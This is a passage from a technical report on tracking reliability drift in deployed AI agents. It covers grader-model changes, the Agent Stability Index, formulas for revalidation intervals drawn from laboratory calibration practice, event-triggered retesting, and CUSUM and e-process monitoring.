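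There is good reason to doubt that the adjusted rise was a steady trend. Zhang and Esposito estimate that the agent's reliability typically moved by 0.075 SD a week, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.041 to 0.142. A random walk at that rate would typically cover 0.33 SD in the 19 weeks between the first and last complete batches, so a rise of 0.53 SD would not be remarkable without any steady tendency to improve. The significance test for the trend treats movements in different batches as unrelated, which would be wrong if reliability followed a random walk. The agent did get better, but the slope gives little reason to expect the same gain in the autumn.

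The index seems to have moved in a few steps rather than as a smooth random walk. When the researchers let it jump freely at the three dates on which the firm had updated the agent, their estimate of the remaining drift hardly changed. When they also allowed a jump in late May, the estimate dropped to zero. The largest step, about 0.34 SD around 1 June, matches nothing in the firm's record of changes to the live agent. It may reflect an unrecorded change, a silent update by the model's provider, or different applicants. The stepwise movement matters for the researchers' estimate that a score stays informative for about five weeks, because the calculation assumes gradual drift.

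### When the grader is another model

Zhang and Esposito argue that each version of a model used as a grader counts as a separate reviewer. As with any change of reviewer, the old and new versions should score the same batch. This is faster with models, because a new grader can score every stored transcript from the past year in an afternoon. A grader can also be wrong without distorting the slope. Kaplan points out that a constant bias cancels when one compares scores from before and after a change, unless the change involves something the grader can't recognise.

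However, subtracting the average gap between two versions doesn't always work. Zhang and Yang had successive versions of three open models score the same research proposals, and found three kinds of change.

| Replacement | What happened to the scores | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | About 0.3 SD more lenient on weak, middling and strong proposals | Correct for the average gap |
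| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.80 SD stricter on weak proposals, 0.43 SD more lenient on strong ones | Rescore the old work, or keep the old grader |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 93 per cent of proposals got the same score | Don't use the new grader |

Gemma's average score changed by only 0.11 SD, so a developer who checked only that might have accepted the new version. An agent that improved from weak to strong would then appear to improve more under the new grader than under the old one. Mistral's new version still wrote a distinct, sensible explanation for each proposal before giving nearly all of them the same score. When the same pair of Mistral models graded computer code, the new version could still tell good code from bad, so a check on one kind of work doesn't show how well a grader will do on another.

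Zhang and Yang suggest making about 200 grading calls on a fixed set of examples before replacing a grader model. The developer first checks whether more than half of the scores are identical, then whether the ranking has changed more than it does when the same grader scores the examples twice, and only then corrects the average. Zhang and Yang set these thresholds after seeing some of their data, but the procedure also gave sensible results on two later pairs of commercial models. The fixed set can still give an inaccurate estimate of the change. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on the fixed examples and 0.73 SD stricter on a larger collection.

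Sometimes the provider changes a grader without notice, or retires the old version before anyone can compare the two. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) therefore uses a set of anchors, which are old answers that people have already scored. The current grader rescores one anchor after every few new answers. The agent can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the grader's scores and the human scores changes, the grader must have changed.

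In one test, a newer model replaced the grader without notice and gave higher scores, by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one anchor for every five new answers, the method detected the change in all 60 runs, though typically only after about 500 answers. With 50 anchors and one for every 20 answers, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs. On a second dataset, the larger design detected it in 50 of 60.

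Li also tried the common shortcut of repeating an ordinary significance test with every new score. This gave a false alarm in 75 per cent of runs in which nothing had changed. A developer who refits the drift slope every week and acts on the first significant result is making the same mistake.

Anchors also need replacing, since the firm's idea of a good answer may change. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) recommends recording each score with the version of the policy that applied at the time. A long reply from March can then keep its good mark even if the manager decides in May that replies should be shorter.

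### The Agent Stability Index

Some researchers would prefer to follow one number that covers every kind of drift. The best-developed proposal is the Agent Stability Index (ASI), which Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, designed for systems in which several agents work together. It combines four scores, each the average of three measures on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable:

ASI = 0.30·C + 0.25·T + 0.25·I + 0.20·B

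C measures the consistency of the agents' answers, reasoning and confidence. T measures how steadily they use their tools, and I measures how well they coordinate. B combines the length of their outputs, new kinds of error and the rate of human intervention. Software recalculates the index over windows of 50 interactions and reports drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

In the paper's 847 simulated workflows, agents drift after a median of 73 interactions, the index falls faster as time goes on, and drifting systems have a success rate of 50.6 per cent, compared with 87.3 per cent for stable ones. The labels that mark answers as correct are also simulated, so these results follow from the simulation's assumptions and can't serve as estimates of any real agent's drift slope. The paper is confusing on this point, because its abstract describes the work as simulation and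 theory, while its limitations section refers to data from financial services and to observation windows of up to 18 months.

The evidence that the index predicts trouble is also circular. Rath finds that systems with a low index need three times as many human interventions as systems with a high one, and have nearly six times as many conflicts between agents. But the index's twelve measures include human intervention and agreement between agents, so sorting systems by the index would produce some difference in both even if the index predicted nothing else.

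The weights are another problem, because human intervention counts for a third of B, or about 7 per cent of the total. If people had to override an otherwise stable agent every time, the index would still be 0.93. Even if all three tool measures fell to zero, it would be exactly 0.75, which is not below the threshold. Improvement can also look like drift, for example when an assistant switches to a better calendar tool. An assistant that always makes the same mistake can look quite stable.

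To test a composite index properly, researchers would have to show that it predicts an outcome outside the index, in real agents, using data that played no role in choosing the weights. Zhang and Esposito come closer by using support tickets, which aren't part of any reviewer's score. But even their index hid important changes. After the firm's April update, it rose by 0.20 SD, while the share of interviews with a critical failure, such as sound and picture drifting out of step, increased by nearly 5 percentage points. Over the whole period, the critical failure rate rose from 2.8 per cent to a peak of 6.3 and then fell to 2.5, so a straight line fitted to it would miss the worst months.

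They recommend reporting each group of measures separately. Kaplan also supports this. In a preliminary run with seven kinds of undesirable behaviour, the overall score didn't change, although two of the seven had clearly got worse. For the office assistant, this means one slope for sending invoices, another for booking meetings and another for calibration. More slopes mean more chances of a false alarm, so the developers should set a stricter threshold for each or confirm any apparent decline with a second test.

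Separate measures can still miss a problem that nobody thought to list. While the firm was trying out new reconnection software on a test version of Zara, the reviewers' overall score fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, but the nine checklist scores barely changed. The reviewers had noticed something that wasn't on the checklist, which is a good reason to include a question about overall quality in every check.

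## From a drift rate to a revalidation interval

A drift slope shows how fast an agent has been changing, but a developer also needs a date for the next test. Mirto and colleagues call this gap in current practice the "missing bridge between observability and obligation". Teams may watch an agent drift without any rule that requires them to retest it. In *The AI Evaluability Gap*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) propose acting on a test result only while confidence that the evidence supports the decision exceeds a threshold fixed in advance. They list several ways to represent that confidence but prescribe none, so the principle alone doesn't produce a date.

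Three simple formulas convert a drift rate into a revalidation interval, the longest time or amount of use allowed between two full tests. The first is for an agent that declines steadily, the second is for one that changes without a consistent direction, and the third weighs the resources needed for testing against the harm from waiting.

### A steady decline

Suppose the office assistant scores 92 per cent, has been losing 0.5 points a week, and must not fall below 88 per cent. Dividing the margin by the drift rate gives (92 − 88) / 0.5, or 8 weeks. But 8 weeks is the developers' best guess of when the score will reach 88 per cent, so there is an even chance that it will already be lower by then.

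A more cautious rule allows for errors in both estimates:

h = (L − F) / s

The revalidation interval is (L − F) / s, where L is the lower bound of the current score, F is the floor, and s is the fastest decline that is plausible given the data. If L is 91 per cent, F is 88 per cent and s is 0.8 points a week, the interval is 3 / 0.8, or 3.75 weeks.

These bounds require a lot of testing. Twelve weekly checks with 200 new probes each give the slope a standard error of 0.18, so its one-sided 95 per cent upper bound is 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.18, or about 0.8. A lower bound of 91 per cent requires a separate test of about 2,000 tasks. With only 200 tasks, as in January, the lower bound is 88.8 per cent and the revalidation interval shrinks to about one week. Srivastava and Sah point out more generally that two systems with the same observed results can justify different decisions because the evidence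 behind them differs.

Using two pessimistic bounds together is stricter than it looks, because both estimates are unlikely to be that wrong at once. If their errors are independent, the developers can instead solve

ŷ − b·h − z · √(SE_y² + h² · SE_b²) = F

where ŷ is the measured score, b is the estimated weekly loss, SE_y and SE_b are their standard errors, and z sets the accepted risk. With z = 1.645, for a 5 per cent risk of being below the floor, the interval is 4.6 weeks. The simpler rule's 3.75 weeks corresponds to a risk of about 1 per cent.

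Both versions assume that the decline continues at the same speed, without sudden changes. They also depend on choosing the right unit, which may be notes stored rather than weeks. If crowding in memory causes the decline and the assistant stores 250 notes a week, the pessimistic slope is 3.2 points per 1,000 notes, and the 3-point margin lasts about 940 notes. At the pace of a quiet August, storing that many could take several months.

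The developers need the new result by the end of the interval, so if grading takes a week, they have to start the test no later than 2.75 weeks in. If the pessimistic slope is zero, the formula gives an infinite interval, which can't be right for an agent whose calibration may still wander.

### Movement without direction

A random walk has no slope to extrapolate, only growing uncertainty about the latest score. If the variance just after a test is P₀ and the drift variance is q per week, the variance after s weeks is P₀ + q·s. The evidence expires when this reaches D², where D is the smallest change that matters:

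s = (D² − P₀) / q

Suppose a 3-point change matters and the assistant's drift variance is 1 squared point per week. A first test with 200 tasks and a success rate of 90 per cent has a variance of 4.5 squared points, so its result stays valid for (3² − 4.5) / 1 = 4.5 weeks. With 100 tasks and the same success rate, the variance is 9 squared points, so the result expires immediately.

Earlier tests help too, because the agent can't have moved far since the last one. If R is the sampling variance of one test and the developers test every h weeks, the variance after each test settles at

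P₀ = [√((q·h)² + 4·q·h·R) − q·h] / 2

Testing every four weeks with 200 tasks brings P₀ down from 4.5 to 2.7, and the result then lasts 6.3 weeks.

Zhang and Esposito, who derived these formulas, applied the expiry rule to the job-interview agent Zara. They took D to be 0.20 standard deviations (SD), the largest change they saw around an update. Apart from the updates, the agent's reliability moved by about 0.086 SD in a typical week, so q is 0.0074. They estimate that the evidence would expire after about five weeks, with a range from 1 to 21 weeks because 14 batches of scores are too few to estimate a variance precisely.

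They measured q between updates because the schedule has to cover changes that nobody recorded, whereas a firm knows when it updates its agent and can test it right afterwards.

The five-week figure also depends heavily on the unexplained jump in late May. If that jump is excluded, the best estimate of q is zero, and under the formula the evidence would stay valid indefinitely. At the upper limit of that estimate, it would stay valid for less than two weeks. Zhang and Esposito suggest reading five weeks as the time after which a firm that relied on its own records would have been wrong by the size of a large update.

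The rule is also lenient, because when the standard deviation equals D, there is about a one-in-three chance that the old score is off by D or more. Replacing D² with D² / 3.84 lowers that chance to 5 per cent. This shortens Zara's horizon from five weeks to about one. For the office assistant it gives a negative number, which means that 200 tasks every four weeks can't support such a claim.

### The cost of testing and the cost of waiting

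A developer with no fixed floor can look for the cheapest schedule. If a test costs c and takes place every h weeks, testing costs c / h per week. Between tests, the variance grows from P₀ to P₀ + q·h, so on average it is P₀ + q·h/2. If each unit of variance costs κ per week, the total weekly cost is

C(h) = c/h + κ · (P₀ + q·h/2)

When sampling error is small compared with the drift between tests, P₀ barely depends on h. Setting the derivative to zero then gives c/h² = κ·q/2, and so

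h* = √(2c / (κ·q))

The loss weight κ measures the cost of uncertainty about an agent's reliability. Uncertainty costs money because a fall in reliability usually adds more failures than an equal rise removes. Suppose an agent performs 10,000 tasks a week and each failure costs $100. If its reliability falls by 1 SD, its failure rate rises by 7 percentage points, but if its reliability rises by 1 SD, its failure rate falls by only 3. An agent equally likely to have fallen or risen by 1 SD therefore has an average failure rate 2 points higher than one whose reliability hasn't changed. That is 200 extra failures a week, so κ is $20,000.

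If a test costs $1,200 and q is 0.0075, close to Zara's rate, the best interval is √(2,400 / 150), or 4 weeks. The table leaves out the cost due to P₀ because it is nearly the same in every row.

| Weeks between tests | Testing, per week | Drift, per week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,200 | $75 | $1,275 |
| 2 | $600 | $150 | $750 |
| 4 | $300 | $300 | $600 |
| 8 | $150 | $600 | $750 |
| 13 | $92 | $975 | $1,067 |

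Testing twice or half as often as the ideal raises the cost by only 25 per cent. Because the ideal frequency depends on the square root of κ, the estimate of κ would have to be wrong by a factor of four to put the frequency off by a factor of two, so a rough estimate is good enough.

A developer who has no estimate of κ can work backwards from the current schedule. Zhang and Esposito didn't calculate the best interval because they didn't know Zara's loss weight, but they report that reviewers' pay was $7,806 a month, or about $3,600 a fortnight. At that price, testing every fortnight is ideal if κ is about $240,000. The firm's managers could then judge whether uncertainty about up to 91,000 interviews a week costs that much.

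The formula assumes that developers fix what a test reveals. Zhang and Esposito prove that if developers can't base repairs on the results, testing costs money without reducing losses. Their own case comes close to this, because results arrived every fortnight but the firm updated the live agent only three times in five months. Testing more often might therefore have achieved little.

The formula also ignores any required minimum. For an office assistant with one manager and 250 tasks a week, κ would be only $500 and the cheapest interval would be 25 weeks, by which time the evidence would have long expired. If the assistant must stay above a minimum, the shorter interval from the earlier rules applies.

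### How laboratories schedule instrument calibration

Laboratories have long faced the same question about how often to check scales and thermometers. They calibrate an instrument by comparing its readings with a reference standard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) states in its *Recommended Calibration Interval* that it generally doesn't require or recommend any set interval. The main international guide is ILAC-G24/OIML D 10, from ILAC, the association of laboratory accreditation bodies, and OIML, the intergovernmental organisation for legal metrology. Its Spanish edition, *Directrices para la determinación de intervalos de recalibración de instrumentos de medición* (2022), advises against fixed intervals unless a standard or a specified method sets one, and describes five ways to revise an interval as results come in.

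| Method | Equivalent for the office assistant | Reliability | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase | Wait longer after a good result, less after a bad one | Medium | Low |
| Control chart | Plot every score and calculate the interval from the drift | High | High |
| Hours of use | Test after a set number of tasks or stored notes | Medium | Medium |
| In-service checks | Run a short daily test, and the full one if it fails | High | Low |
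| Other statistics | Pool the results of many copies | Medium | High |

The ratings are ILAC and OIML's own and apply to instruments.

#### Staircase adjustment

The staircase method needs only the latest result. The 2007 edition of ILAC and OIML's *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments*, now superseded, gives the example of extending the interval if the instrument's error is within 80 per cent of the permitted maximum. For an assistant allowed to fall 4 points, from 92 to 88 per cent, this means extending the interval if it has lost less than 3.2 points.

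The size of the steps matters more than it seems. Suppose the developers multiply the interval by 1 + a after a pass and by 1 − b after a failure. The interval stops drifting when the two balance:

R · ln(1 + a) + (1 − R) · ln(1 − b) = 0

where R is the share of tests that the agent passes. Doubling after a pass and halving after a failure sounds sensible, but it settles where R is one half, so the agent would fail every other test. To settle at 95 per cent with extensions of 10 per cent, the developers would have to cut the interval by 84 per cent after each failure.

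A staircase also takes time to settle on an interval. *Stochastic and Reactive Methods* (2004) compares ways of scheduling calibrations for atomic clocks. One method models the clock's error as a Wiener process, the continuous form of a random walk. The methods that respond only to the latest results took a long time to reach a stable interval, and an agent that changes models every few months might never reach one.

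ILAC and OIML warn against stretching intervals very far with this method, because a failure then casts doubt on everything measured since the last passed check. If the office assistant fails its first check in six months, someone may have to recheck six months of invoices.

#### Charts, hours of use and in-service checks

A control chart is the laboratory equivalent of fitting a slope. The laboratory plots results over time, calculates their scatter and drift, and works out the interval from both. ILAC and OIML note that this method requires considerable knowledge of how the equipment varies and doesn't suit equipment without drift. It has a further weakness for agents, because points plotted before a change of model or memory system describe a different agent.

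Counting hours of use suits equipment that wears out, such as thermocouples at extreme temperatures. Its cost rises and falls with the workload, and it is easier for agents than for instruments because software can count tasks and notes automatically. But ILAC and OIML advise against it for equipment that deteriorates on the shelf. An idle assistant also deteriorates, because clients change their addresses while it isn't working. The developers should therefore set limits on both use and time, and test at whichever comes first, for example 940 notes or 3.75 weeks.

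In-service checks test a few critical properties daily or more often, and the instrument goes for a full calibration only when it fails one of these checks. This keeps the equipment in use for as long as possible. For the office assistant, a daily set of 20 probes could include invoices to clients who have moved. ILAC and OIML point out that the instrument may fail in a way the quick check doesn't cover, and that the checking device may also change. Agents have both problems, since their probes can leak and their graders can become stricter.

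### Reliability targets

A laboratory chooses how often it is willing to find an instrument out of tolerance. NASA's *Metrology and Calibration* (2018) defines end-of-period reliability as the probability that an instrument is still within tolerance when its interval ends. NIST's *Assignment and Adjustment of Calibration Intervals for Laboratory Standards* (2019) sets a reliability target of 99 per cent for critical components, which contribute more than 25 per cent of a measurement's uncertainty, and 95 per cent for secondary components, which contribute between 1 and 25 per cent.

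A developer could rank an agent's properties in the same way, by their share of the possible harm. Sending invoices might get the 99 per cent target and choosing meeting times the 95 per cent one. In the steady-decline example, the same data support a revalidation interval of 4.6 weeks at the 95 per cent target and 3.75 weeks at the 99 per cent target.

It is much harder to show that an agent has met its target. Even if every test comes back within tolerance, establishing 95 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence takes 59 tests, and establishing 99 per cent reliability at the same confidence takes 299. At one test a month, that is about 5 years and 25 years respectively, and an agent is unlikely to stay unchanged for that long.

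Laboratories get around this by pooling calibration results from similar instruments. NASA accepts that the risk of wrongly accepting a faulty instrument is about 2 per cent if the observed reliability is 95 per cent from 20 to 39 calibrations, 93 per cent from 40 to 69, or 92 per cent from 70 or more. The method doesn't apply to fewer than 20 calibrations. The instruments must share a manufacturer, model, specification, calibration procedure and interval.

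### Where agents differ from instruments

Copies of an agent easily meet NASA's conditions for pooling, but they are in one way too similar. Two thermometers of the same model wear separately, whereas a fault in a shared language model reaches every copy on the same day. If the results of m copies have a correlation of ρ, they are worth only

m / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent results. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred assistants provide about as much evidence as two. Yet their memories can diverge widely, so a pooled interval may be much too long for the few assistants whose memories have gone wrong.

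Testing an agent also doesn't change it. NIST notes that periodic recalibration resets values. If an instrument has drifted, a technician can often adjust it and check it again, so the next interval starts from a known state. After the office assistant passes a test, it continues to decline from its current level.

Suppose the developers test the assistant on 2,000 tasks each time, and its score falls by the expected 0.5 points a week. The first interval is 3.75 weeks. By then the assistant scores about 90.1 per cent, with a lower bound of 89.0, so the next interval is 1.3 weeks and the one after that is about three days. More testing can't keep the assistant above the floor, so the developers have to repair it, for example by cleaning its memory. Restoring an old memory snapshot is the closest equivalent to resetting an instrument, but it erases everything the assistant has learned since.

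Finally, agents can jump. An interval can't predict a jump, but it limits how long one goes unnoticed. If jumps occur at random r times a week and each costs J a week until the next test, when the developers repair the fault, a jump lasts half an interval on average. The cheapest schedule then has a familiar form:

h* = √(2c / (r·J))

If a test costs $1,200, a jump occurs every 20 weeks and the loss is $3,000 a week, the interval is again 4 weeks. The formula works only when jumps are rare compared with tests.

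### The shortest interval governs

An agent's many properties can reach their limits at different times. The figures in the table are invented, except those already worked out for the overall success rate and undirected movement.

| Property of the office assistant | Calculation | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices sent correctly | (98.5 − 97) / 0.6 points a week | 2.5 weeks |
| Overall success rate | (91 − 88) / 0.8 points a week | 3.75 weeks |
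| Quality of drafts (wanders) | (9 − 2.7) / 1 squared point a week | 6.3 weeks |
| Overconfidence | (10 − 5) / 0.6 points a week | 8.3 weeks |
| False share of memory | (5 − 3) / 0.4 points per 1,000 notes | 5,000 notes, or 20 weeks |

For overconfidence and false notes, high values are bad, so the calculation uses an upper bound and a ceiling instead of a lower bound and a floor.

If the developers run only full tests, they have to run one every 2.5 weeks, because the claim about invoices expires then. If they used the average of the five intervals, about 8 weeks, the assistant could send too many wrong invoices for more than a month. They could instead test invoices alone every 2.5 weeks and everything else every 3.75 weeks. ILAC and OIML accept that a partial calibration is sometimes enough. A partial test renews only the evidence for what it covers, so the developers need to record a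 separate expiry date for each property.

The shortest interval can be too short because measured slopes differ by chance. Suppose an agent has ten properties with equal margins and none of them is changing. The worst of the ten pessimistic slopes will typically be about twice as steep as an average one, which makes the shortest interval about half as long as it should be. That interval therefore needs confirming with more data.

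### Choosing a first interval

A new agent has no measured drift rate from which to set its first revalidation interval. For measuring equipment, ILAC and OIML recommend basing the first interval on a risk assessment, and many of their factors carry over to agents: how accurate the results must be, how likely the equipment is to exceed its limits, how heavily people will use it, what is known about similar equipment, how good the checks between calibrations are, and what the law requires. In the 2007 edition of their guidance, they warned that the "engineering intuition" behind many first intervals isn't reliable enough to keep those intervals without review.

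Accreditation bodies prefer to start with a short interval. The *Policy on measurement traceability* (2024) from INAB, Ireland's accreditation body, refers to a conservatively short first interval and requires laboratories to recalibrate equipment before its accuracy is likely to change significantly. NIST recommends checking cast-iron weights after 6 months instead of the usual 24 until the laboratory has data showing they are stable. It also advises checking new liquid-in-glass thermometers at the freezing point of water at least monthly for their first 6 months.

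One week is a reasonable first revalidation interval for an agent. It is the short end of Zhang and Esposito's range, though that range comes from a single agent. After 12 weekly checks, the developers can replace this guess with an interval calculated from their own agent's results.

Testing the agent with a padded memory before release can give a rough estimate of the drift rate. If 3,000 extra notes lower the score by 6 points, the loss is 2 points per 1,000 notes. A margin of 3 points would then last 1,500 notes, or 6 weeks at 250 notes a week. The test covers only crowding, so it can justify shortening the first interval if the loss is rapid, but not lengthening it if the loss is slow.

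Twelve weeks without a jump are also weak evidence that the agent won't jump later. An agent with a 22 per cent chance of a jump each week would still go 12 weeks without one about 5 per cent of the time. The revalidation interval therefore needs an upper limit, however low the measured drift rate is.

NIST's rules for written schedules would suit agents well. A laboratory can't just promise to recalibrate "as needed". NIST's example of acceptable wording sets a starting interval of one year, lists the evidence that would justify extending it, and limits it to five years. The office assistant's schedule could start with weekly tests for 12 weeks, then use the shortest calculated interval, up to eight weeks. NIST also lists inadequate reasons for changing an interval, including lack of money for calibration, loss of competent staff and poor tracking of due dates.

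## Events that should trigger a new test, and monitoring between tests

When an agent is tested only on a fixed schedule, a sudden fault goes unnoticed for half the interval between tests on average. Suppose the office assistant handles 250 tasks a week, normally fails on 5 per cent of them, and has a full test every eight weeks. A fault that doubles its failure rate will go unnoticed for four weeks on average and cause about 50 extra failures.

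### Three policies and what each one misses

Developers can retest on fixed dates, after certain events, or when live results look wrong.

Calendar testing is most useful for catching changes that nobody has recorded or noticed, such as a slow decline in memory, a shift in the clients' business or an unannounced change by the model's provider. Besides the delay, its drawback is that the test dates are unrelated to risk. The developers may run a full test on an agent that hasn't changed, then replace its model the next day.

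Event-triggered testing concentrates effort right after a change, when faults are most likely. But it depends on a complete record of changes. The largest sudden change in the reliability of Zara, the job-interview agent, matched nothing in its firm's records. Also, a team that edits its prompts every day would have to test constantly, and might start to ignore its own testing rule.

Continuous monitoring is the fastest way to detect a fault that affects many tasks whose outcomes soon become known. But it covers only what users happen to ask for. If nobody asks the assistant for anything forbidden in six months, its live results provide no evidence that it would refuse. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, therefore adds scheduled challenges, in which testers deliberately cause failures to see whether safeguards and monitors respond. The assistant's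 developers could feed their monitor the results of a deliberately broken copy and measure how long it takes to raise an alarm.

The policies cover each other's gaps, so it makes sense to combine them. For the riskiest uses, Srivastava suggests daily automated checks, weekly human review, monthly retests of safeguards and a new authorisation at least every 90 days. For the least risky, the automated checks are monthly and the other three steps are yearly. These intervals are illustrative defaults and are not based on data.

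### Which events void which evidence

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose that banks keep a profile of each agent they deploy, describing what the agent may do, in what setting, with how much autonomy and under what controls. Each profile also has a validity interval and an invalidation list, which names the changes that would end its validity early. Their sample profile for a coding agent lasts one month or until any material change to the model, tools or controls, whichever comes first. Changes that would ordinarily void a profile include a new area of work, a more consequential kind of action and the loss of a critical control.

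Srivastava proposes a register that lists each piece of evidence separately, along with the parts of the system it depends on. A change then affects each piece of evidence according to the size of the change and how much that evidence relies on the changed part.

| Size of the change | Evidence depends critically on the part | Part is relevant to the evidence | Part is peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
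| Patch | Review | Still valid | Still valid |
| Minor | Retest | Review | Still valid |
| Major | Void | Retest | Review |

In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked for a retest can support existing use until a set deadline, but it can't justify new permissions. If a record lists no dependencies, any change larger than a patch requires a retest.

Such a register could save a lot of work. Suppose the firm's mail server refuses to send invoices to any address outside an approved list. A test of that block doesn't depend on the assistant's model, so its result still holds after a model upgrade, while the tests of drafting and scheduling would need to be rerun.

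The weak point is deciding what counts as a patch, because the length of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. A single line added to Claude Code's system prompt caused a 3 per cent drop that weeks of testing had missed. Developers should therefore run at least their regression tests after every prompt change.

Srivastava also acknowledges that the register doesn't model how small patches add up. If each of 20 patches lowers the assistant's performance by 0.2 percentage points, together they use up a 4-point margin without triggering a retest. The developers could count patches and treat, say, every tenth one as a major change.

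The next table applies these ideas to the office assistant. The test scopes are suggestions based on how each kind of change tends to cause failures.

| Event | What to retest | What may still stand |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Everything, including calibration, with the current memory and with an empty one | Tests of blocks that work outside the model |
| New system prompt | The whole regression set and calibration | Tests of the tools themselves |
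| Changed tool | Every task that uses the tool, with the current memory, since old examples may teach the old usage | Results for tasks that never use it |
| Wider permission | The newly possible actions, including requests the agent should refuse | Results for earlier actions, if their limits haven't changed |
| Memory migration | Recall of old facts, replaced facts and facts about similar clients | Tests with an empty memory |
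| New user group | Typical tasks from that group, and requests where one user's notes could affect another's work | Results for the original users, if their memories stay separate |

No one has shown that either scheme works in practice. Srivastava describes the register as an untested proposal. The central problem is deciding which changes need a full new evaluation and which need only a limited one, and Hsu and colleagues list it as an open research question.

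### Whether anyone can measure how fast evidence decays

Evidence can also weaken without any recorded event. Srivastava and Sah illustrate this with an exponential curve:

Conf(t) = Conf₀ · e^(−λ(t − t₀))

Conf₀ is the confidence, at the time of the test t₀, that the evidence supports a decision, and λ is the rate at which that confidence decays. The evidence expires when confidence falls to τ, the threshold the decision requires, which happens ln(Conf₀ / τ) / λ after the test. If confidence starts at 0.95, the threshold is 0.80 and λ is 0.05 a week, the evidence lasts 3.4 weeks.

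Srivastava and Sah want to base retest dates on an estimated λ, but they don't estimate one for any system. They also note that real decay is often sudden. They define confidence as a property of the evidence, not of the agent, so nobody can read it from a log.

If faults occur at random at a constant rate of λ a week, the chance that an agent has had none after *t* weeks is e^(−λt). This smooth curve describes a large group of agents, whereas a single agent's earlier test result stops being valid all at once when a fault occurs. A developer can approximate the fault rate by measuring how often a new test overturns an old result.

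The developer estimates λ by dividing the number of faults by the weeks of observation. A single agent produces very few faults, so the estimate is imprecise. Two faults in a year give a λ of 0.038 a week, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.005 to 0.14. Across that interval, with the same starting confidence and threshold, the evidence could expire after anywhere from 1 to 37 weeks.

Pooling data from many agents would narrow this range. But the rate isn't constant, because faults cluster around updates. An event-triggered test should catch those faults, so λ is most useful for faults that follow no known event.

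### Adding up failures with CUSUM

Monitoring avoids the need to predict when a fault will come. A common method is CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial inspection. It keeps a score that rises with each failure and falls slightly with each success:

S_n = max(0, S_{n−1} + w_n)

S_n is the score after task *n*, and w_n is the weight of that task's outcome. For the office assistant, it works as follows:

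1. The developers choose the normal failure rate, 5 per cent, and a bad rate they want to catch, 10 per cent.
2. They calculate the weights. A failure is twice as likely at the bad rate, so it adds ln(0.10 / 0.05) = 0.693. A success is slightly less likely, so it adds ln(0.90 / 0.95), which is −0.054.
3. The score starts at zero and changes after every graded task. Whenever it would fall below zero, it stays at zero.
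4. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 4.

Six failures in a row would set off the alarm, as would seven within 22 tasks. While the assistant works normally, each task lowers the score by 0.017 on average, so it stays near zero. If the failure rate doubles, each task raises the score by 0.021 on average, and the alarm takes an average of about 160 tasks. Dividing the threshold of 4 by 0.021 gives a higher figure, about 190, because it ignores the floor at zero, which limits how far a run of successes can set the score back.

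The threshold determines how the developers trade delay against false alarms. All figures are approximate averages.

| Alarm threshold | Tasks to catch a doubled failure rate | Tasks between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 110 | 1,300 |
| 4 | 160 | 3,800 |
| 5 | 210 | 11,000 |
| 6 | 255 | 30,000 |

Raising the threshold by one point delays detection by about 50 tasks but makes false alarms nearly three times rarer. At 250 tasks a week, a threshold of 4 gives a false alarm about every 15 weeks, and a threshold of 5 about every 44 weeks.

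Smaller faults take longer to catch. If the failure rate rises only to 7 per cent, the score no longer tends to climb, and an alarm takes about 600 tasks to trigger.

The weights given to failures and successes also matter. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that store ready-made answers and drop an answer after too many votes against it. It proves that vote counters with a floor or ceiling are CUSUMs with badly chosen weights. When failures and successes count equally, evidence against an answer builds up only if it fails more than half the time. If the failure rate rises from 5 to 25 per cent, a weight of 7 for failures and 1 for successes catches the change in 41 uses, nearly six times faster than equal weights at the same rate of false alarms.

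Counters without a floor or ceiling can be even worse, because an entry with a long good record can fail many times before the counter flags it. In a test where researchers changed some facts, two common kinds of counter left about half of the 156 outdated entries in use at the end, compared with 2 per cent for a properly weighted CUSUM. A developer could therefore run one CUSUM for the whole agent and others for its most-used notes.

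All these delays are measured in graded tasks. If the manager grades one task in ten, 160 graded tasks take more than six weeks and the fault causes about 80 extra failures, which is worse than testing every eight weeks.

Some signals can be monitored without grading the agent's work. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes CUSUM alarms that respond to surprising behaviour while an agent is still working. The monitors learn normal behaviour from healthy runs, so they need no examples of failure. But the experiments used only four narrow kinds of planted fault, and unusual behaviour isn't always wrong. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, suggests other signals, such as users' corrections and error rates in particular groups.

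Xie also warns that an agent's successive results depend on each other. If ten invoices to one client fail for the same reason, a CUSUM that counts them as ten independent failures will raise an alarm too easily. The developers could count them as one failure.

### Looking at the data again and again

Ordinary significance tests are unreliable for continuous monitoring. A 5 per cent false-alarm rate applies to a single check, at a sample size chosen in advance. Checking after every task adds another chance of a false alarm each time, which is why the repeated test that Li examined raised so many. In runs with a real change, 16 of its 60 "detections" came before the change.

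*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes the opposite mistake, in which a team watches a dashboard and releases its agent as soon as the number looks good. The remedy is a test that remains valid whenever the team decides to stop. It works like a series of bets, and the developers can use it to bet against the claim that the assistant fails on at most 5 per cent of tasks. They start with an imaginary £1 and multiply it after each task:

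E_n = E_{n−1} · (1 + b · (y_n − p₀))

Here y_n is 1 if task *n* failed and 0 if it succeeded, p₀ is 0.05, and *b* is the size of the bet. With a *b* of 1.05, the stake doubles after a failure and shrinks by about 5 per cent after a success. If the claim is true, the bets don't favour the developers, and the chance that the stake will ever reach £20 is at most 1 in 20. They can therefore check the stake after every task and stop when they like. Statisticians call this stake an e-process, and *CELEUS* (2026) uses the same tool to evaluate language models as graded answers come in.

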